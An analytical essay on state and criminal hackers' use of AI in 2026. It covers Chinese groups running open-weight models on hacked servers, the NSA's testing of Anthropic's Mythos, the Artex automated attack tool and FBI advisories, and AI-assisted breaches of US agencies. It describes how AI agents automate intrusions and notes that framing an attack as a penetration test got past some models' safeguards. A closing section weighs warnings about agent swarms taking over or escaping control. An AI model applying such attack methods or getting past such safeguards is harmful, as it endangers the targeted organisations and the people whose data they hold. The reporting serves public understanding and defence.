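Two days before Anthropic's report, Google published its own. Its investigators suspected that a Chinese espionage group had installed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on cloud systems it had broken into. The group, which Google calls UNC6508, had been attacking North American research institutions since 2023, at first through REDCap, a program for building surveys and databases. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, quoted Google's Luke McNamara as saying that the hackers' methods were broadly consistent with years of Chinese-linked activity.

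*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explained that a model on a hacked system runs on the victim's computing power and sends no requests to an outside AI service. The group may still have been experimenting. Gizmodo quoted Google's statement that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools". China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

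Just Security had argued that Anthropic could discover and stop GTG-1002 only because the hackers used a proprietary model, which let Anthropic see their requests and close their accounts. If hackers run a model on a hacked server, there is no account to close, and the server's owner has to notice the intruder, perhaps from unexplained computing costs. AI companies could therefore report fewer state hackers even as more state hackers used AI.

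Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), one China-linked group had tried to use Gemini to design a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. The group did not get past trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved. In a separate case, a suspected criminal used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* mentions the six-hour figure directly after the Chinese activity without saying that it comes from a criminal case, which makes China's hackers look more advanced than Google had found.

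Google's tone changed over the next ten weeks. In late October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using systems such as Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released for defence. On 16 November, Google titled its next threat report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The same day, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) said that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks and promoted a Gemini-based product to stop them.

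## Officials' warnings in 2026: Mythos and Artex

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a restricted line of models notable for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That August the Times published a long article on how the American military and spy agencies were coping with such models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted it as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. The reprint names no reporter, so the article's judgments can be attributed to the Times but not to Sanger.

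### American use of Mythos

The Times described a divided administration. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products in a dispute over limits on their military use, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, wanted Mythos. Senior NSA officials argued that patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. The agency kept some access on an "experimental" basis. It was also using Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

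Current and former officials told the Times that the NSA was testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. The Times did not report any successful break-ins. In June, Ferreira (2026) had relayed a stronger claim in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, that the agency was already using the model in operations and had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working at the agency. The two accounts may describe the same work, since the owners of a foreign network would consider such a test an attack.

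Later in June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the NSA could no longer use the newest version of Mythos. The administration had barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who built them, from Anthropic's latest models. It lifted the ban two weeks later without explaining why.

A senior official who had recently left the government told the Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". This is probably too strong. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) described a letter to the administration from more than 100 security experts and executives, who wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models for the same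 work. The signatories wanted the ban on foreigners lifted, so they had a reason to play down how special Mythos was. But if they were right, the NSA could still have done this work without Mythos, using a worse tool.

The phrase also marks a change since Stuxnet. Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama worried about giving other countries an excuse to use cyberweapons, while the former official quoted in 2026 was concerned that America would be without such a weapon.

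### How far behind China is

Jen Easterly, who ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) under Biden, gave the Times one of its more careful warnings. The article had said that AI could supercharge intrusions like Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese campaign against American telecommunications companies. Easterly said that officials were worrying about such threats before AI was in the news every day, but that "the potential for AI to amplify those capabilities" made the problem more urgent. She did not say that AI had already amplified them. Volt Typhoon's hackers mostly signed in with stolen credentials, so the most likely effect of AI would be to let the same number of people do that in many more places.

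How soon this might happen depends partly on how good China's models are. The Times cited unnamed American experts who thought China was perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, though probably years behind in making the chips that power them. Opponents of slowing AI development, some of them in the administration, feared losing what they believed was a lead of about six months. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that some officials put America 6 to 12 months ahead in using AI for national defence.

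These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily show a shrinking lead. A country can build a model quickly and take years to get its army to use it well. None of the people who gave the estimates explained how they had reached them. If the experts are right, China nearly caught up in models while staying well behind in chips. That bears on the hope, in Sanger's first article on AI and war, that limits on chip sales would delay Chinese AI weapons.

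### The nuclear comparison

John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Times found the comparison understandable. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and it was trying to delay the Soviet Union from getting one. In 2026 American officials also expected to lose their lead in AI, which was a lead of only months.

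The article then gave its own reasons why the comparison is limited. Only states held nuclear weapons in those years, while private companies build AI and sell it to almost anyone. The basic technology of nuclear weapons has changed little in 80 years, but companies update many of the most powerful models every week and discover what the models can do as they go. A government can therefore expect an assessment of a rival's warheads to stay accurate for some time, but not an assessment of a model.

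Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, written nine days after the Mythos announcement, also made the nuclear comparison but had a different worry. Krishnan argued that Mythos had broken down the barrier between state hackers and everyone else. That is nearly the opposite of the early nuclear age, when only one government had managed to build the bomb.

Hacking differs from nuclear weapons in two other ways. First, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but states hack each other every day, so Sanger's comparison with a thermostat fits better. If a model makes hacking easier, the most likely result is more of the spying and theft that already goes on. Second, a bomb does nothing to protect a city from another bomb, but a system's owner can use the same search for vulnerabilities as an attacker to find out what to fix.

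The comparison is more useful for arms control. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who served on the National Security Council, told the Times that Washington couldn't get China to engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence, but that the Chinese "appear more interested in the case of AI". Some Chinese officials had privately discussed limits of some kind, but nobody knew how these would work. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't count copies of a released model, which anyone can make.

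### Warner's claim about classified systems

At a hearing of the Senate banking committee on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Mythos had needed only hours, not weeks, to get into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. Warner said that this came from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more limited account. Finley reported that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software. The model identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

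The distinction matters because finding a flaw is only the start of a break-in. An attacker also has to write a working exploit, get it to the machine and avoid being caught. Governments keep their classified networks apart from the public internet, so a foreign hacker would first need a way in, as the Americans did at Natanz. People testing their own systems can skip that step, but it is unclear from the official's account whether these testers did.

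The official's correction did not quite contradict Warner. The official said that finding the flaws in hours was not the same as exploiting them in hours, but did not say that Mythos had failed to exploit them or how many systems had flaws, so "almost all" remains unconfirmed. Warner was repeating someone else's account, and the official, speaking for the government, had good reason to make the result sound less frightening. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The safest reading is that Mythos quickly found serious flaws in a test designed to find them.

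### Artex

A Chinese engineer, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as Li Puhua, released Artex in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defenders. It automates much of penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a long-standing practice. The user types in a goal, and AI agents turn it into commands, survey the target and try to break in. If they succeed, they can take data out.

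Artex has no model of its own and works with almost any, including Claude and OpenAI's models. Mythos differs in that its capabilities are in the model itself, and Anthropic decides who may use it. Hackers adapted Artex for attacks within weeks of its release.

The FBI issued an advisory on 13 November. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported its central finding, that in some intrusions attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the advisory's text, in which that figure has a footnote, so the FBI probably took it from published research and not from its own cases. The figure also covers only "some" intrusions, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical one takes.

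The advisory also listed real victims. Criminals stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Hackers attacked ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Microsoft attributed this attack to Chinese state hackers. Amazon found Chinese-linked groups stealing credentials for AI services and using them, at the victims' expense, to run models that searched for more credentials.

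The FBI found that the hackers' own copies of Artex most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. These had no noticeable safeguards when a user described an attack as a penetration test. A six-month lead in the best models is therefore less reassuring, because hackers who can get into a bank with a cheap model have no pressing need for an American one. The government review of new models that the Times described also exempts open models.

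*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounted how a tool similar to Artex, built from two free agent programs, spent four days in early July attacking Taiwan's government, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream described the attack as nearly autonomous but could not tell which model the hackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken in but did not name a culprit.

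Lee argues that Chinese models make such attacks harder to trace, because their makers don't publish threat reports as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But outsiders can still find evidence. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

Li removed Artex's public code on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it, but copies and modified versions kept circulating, along with a commercial edition. In early November the security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427 panels over nearly six months, about 90 percent of them first seen after Li withdrew the code. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these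 panels, so neither figure is a count of attackers.

The advisory came out during a run of failures that included a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and trouble at several large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting any of the outages to Artex, though the timing encouraged suspicion. Companies or officials had already attributed several of them to technical faults.

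### The breaches at American agencies

Three weeks later, on 4 December, Dustin Volz, Julian E. Barnes and Glenn Thrush reported in the Times that China-linked hackers were probably behind several recent breaches of American government networks. Constantin (2026) wrote in a summary of the article, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, that officials had grown more confident since November, when early signs pointed to China.

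Officials were more confident about some breaches than others. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had entered a system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. Officials and outside experts said only that such hackers had likely used Artex to break into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country consult. Some of them thought such hackers had also likely used Artex to attack the Agriculture Department, which caused outages in the systems that pay farmers.

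The use of Artex in all three attacks is, on its own, weak evidence of Chinese involvement, though the New York Post treated it as a major sign. Anyone could download the program, and the FBI had said three weeks earlier that "a variety" of attackers were using it, among them the thieves who robbed the South Korean institutions. A tool that criminals also use would be good cover for a state that wanted to hide its role. Officials may have had stronger evidence that they did not make public. The Times also had research from SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented, so its reporting did not rely entirely on unnamed officials.

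Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the Times that China's hackers are often among the first to use a better tool. This makes China a plausible suspect but isn't evidence that it was involved. Officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

The Times said it was unclear how serious any of the breaches were. The CIA system was unclassified, and analysts used it to study publicly available information. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story, called the CIA and FBI networks "sensitive", which could lead readers to think secrets were stolen. The police database may be more worrying because a foreign spy service could use it to learn whom American investigators were looking for, but nobody has said publicly what the hackers took from it.

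The CIA declined to comment to the Times, and the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not respond. China's embassy did not immediately answer Reuters, though Beijing regularly denies such accusations. President Trump had already acknowledged one FBI breach in an interview with Fox News, calling it "not good" and saying that the government might learn something from it.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026), the officials and specialists in the Times article largely saw the breaches as an early sign of a fast-growing threat from both petty criminals and intelligence agencies. The breaches are modest evidence for this forecast until someone establishes what the hackers got.

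### Whether attack or defence gains more

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that success in cyberspace has generally depended on whether attackers exploit a flaw before defenders fix it. AI can help both sides work faster. In 2023 Tom Burt of Microsoft told Sanger that defenders would gain more from it. After the Mythos announcement, The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* argued that the odds now favoured attackers. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, thought it unclear whether defenders could protect so many vulnerable targets in time.

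Artex typically exploits flaws that are already public but that the target has not patched. An organisation that installs updates promptly would be safe from much of this, whatever model the attacker used. The attackers' advantage comes from neglected systems, which Artex is good at finding. The FBI listed supplier portals, old services and employee applications among its entry points. Most large organisations have some of these, which is why telling everyone to patch has never been enough.

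Artex is fast, but it makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that Artex's users were "trading off on stealth" and on depth. John Hultquist of Google had suggested that spies might avoid automation for this reason, but a spy who wants only what can be taken in a week might accept the trade-off. The alarms help only if someone acts on them quickly. Amazon executives warned that attackers could move fast and blend in even though the tools left recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*).

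Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, interviewed experts who think established security practice can contain the danger. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne objected to the "magical thinking" that AI will be able to hack everything and so control everything. Matt Hartman, formerly of CISA, wanted companies to monitor their AI agents, restrict what they can do and watch for odd behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the swarm would break in, survive or escape the police.

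These experts were mainly answering fears of AI agents running out of control, and not all of their reassurance applies to state hackers. OpenAI can restrict its own agents but not a hacker's copy of Artex running DeepSeek. Matt Tait, a former specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, pointed out that Anthropic's best models can't escape and run elsewhere because they need what are effectively supercomputers, but hackers can use Artex without any such escape. The advice on monitoring and limiting access applies more broadly, because defenders can follow it without knowing whether an intruder is a person or a program.

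In its second notice, on 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from Artex to AI attack tools in general and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It did not name any victims or give the number of incidents. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reported that the bureau had listed 102 internet addresses and other traces for defenders to look for. It also advised organisations to let their systems isolate intruders automatically, but to keep human approval for payments. According to ThreatRoundup, people were still choosing the targets and supervising the attacks.

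Automatic isolation addresses the worry Eric Schmidt raised with Sanger in 2023 about attacks too fast for human decisions, but a false alarm can shut down a hospital or a payment system. Somebody also has to install and maintain the isolation system. CISA, which had helped federal, state and local bodies respond to AI-driven attacks, had lost many of its staff to job cuts and had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, responded to the Times report by calling on the administration to rebuild the agency.
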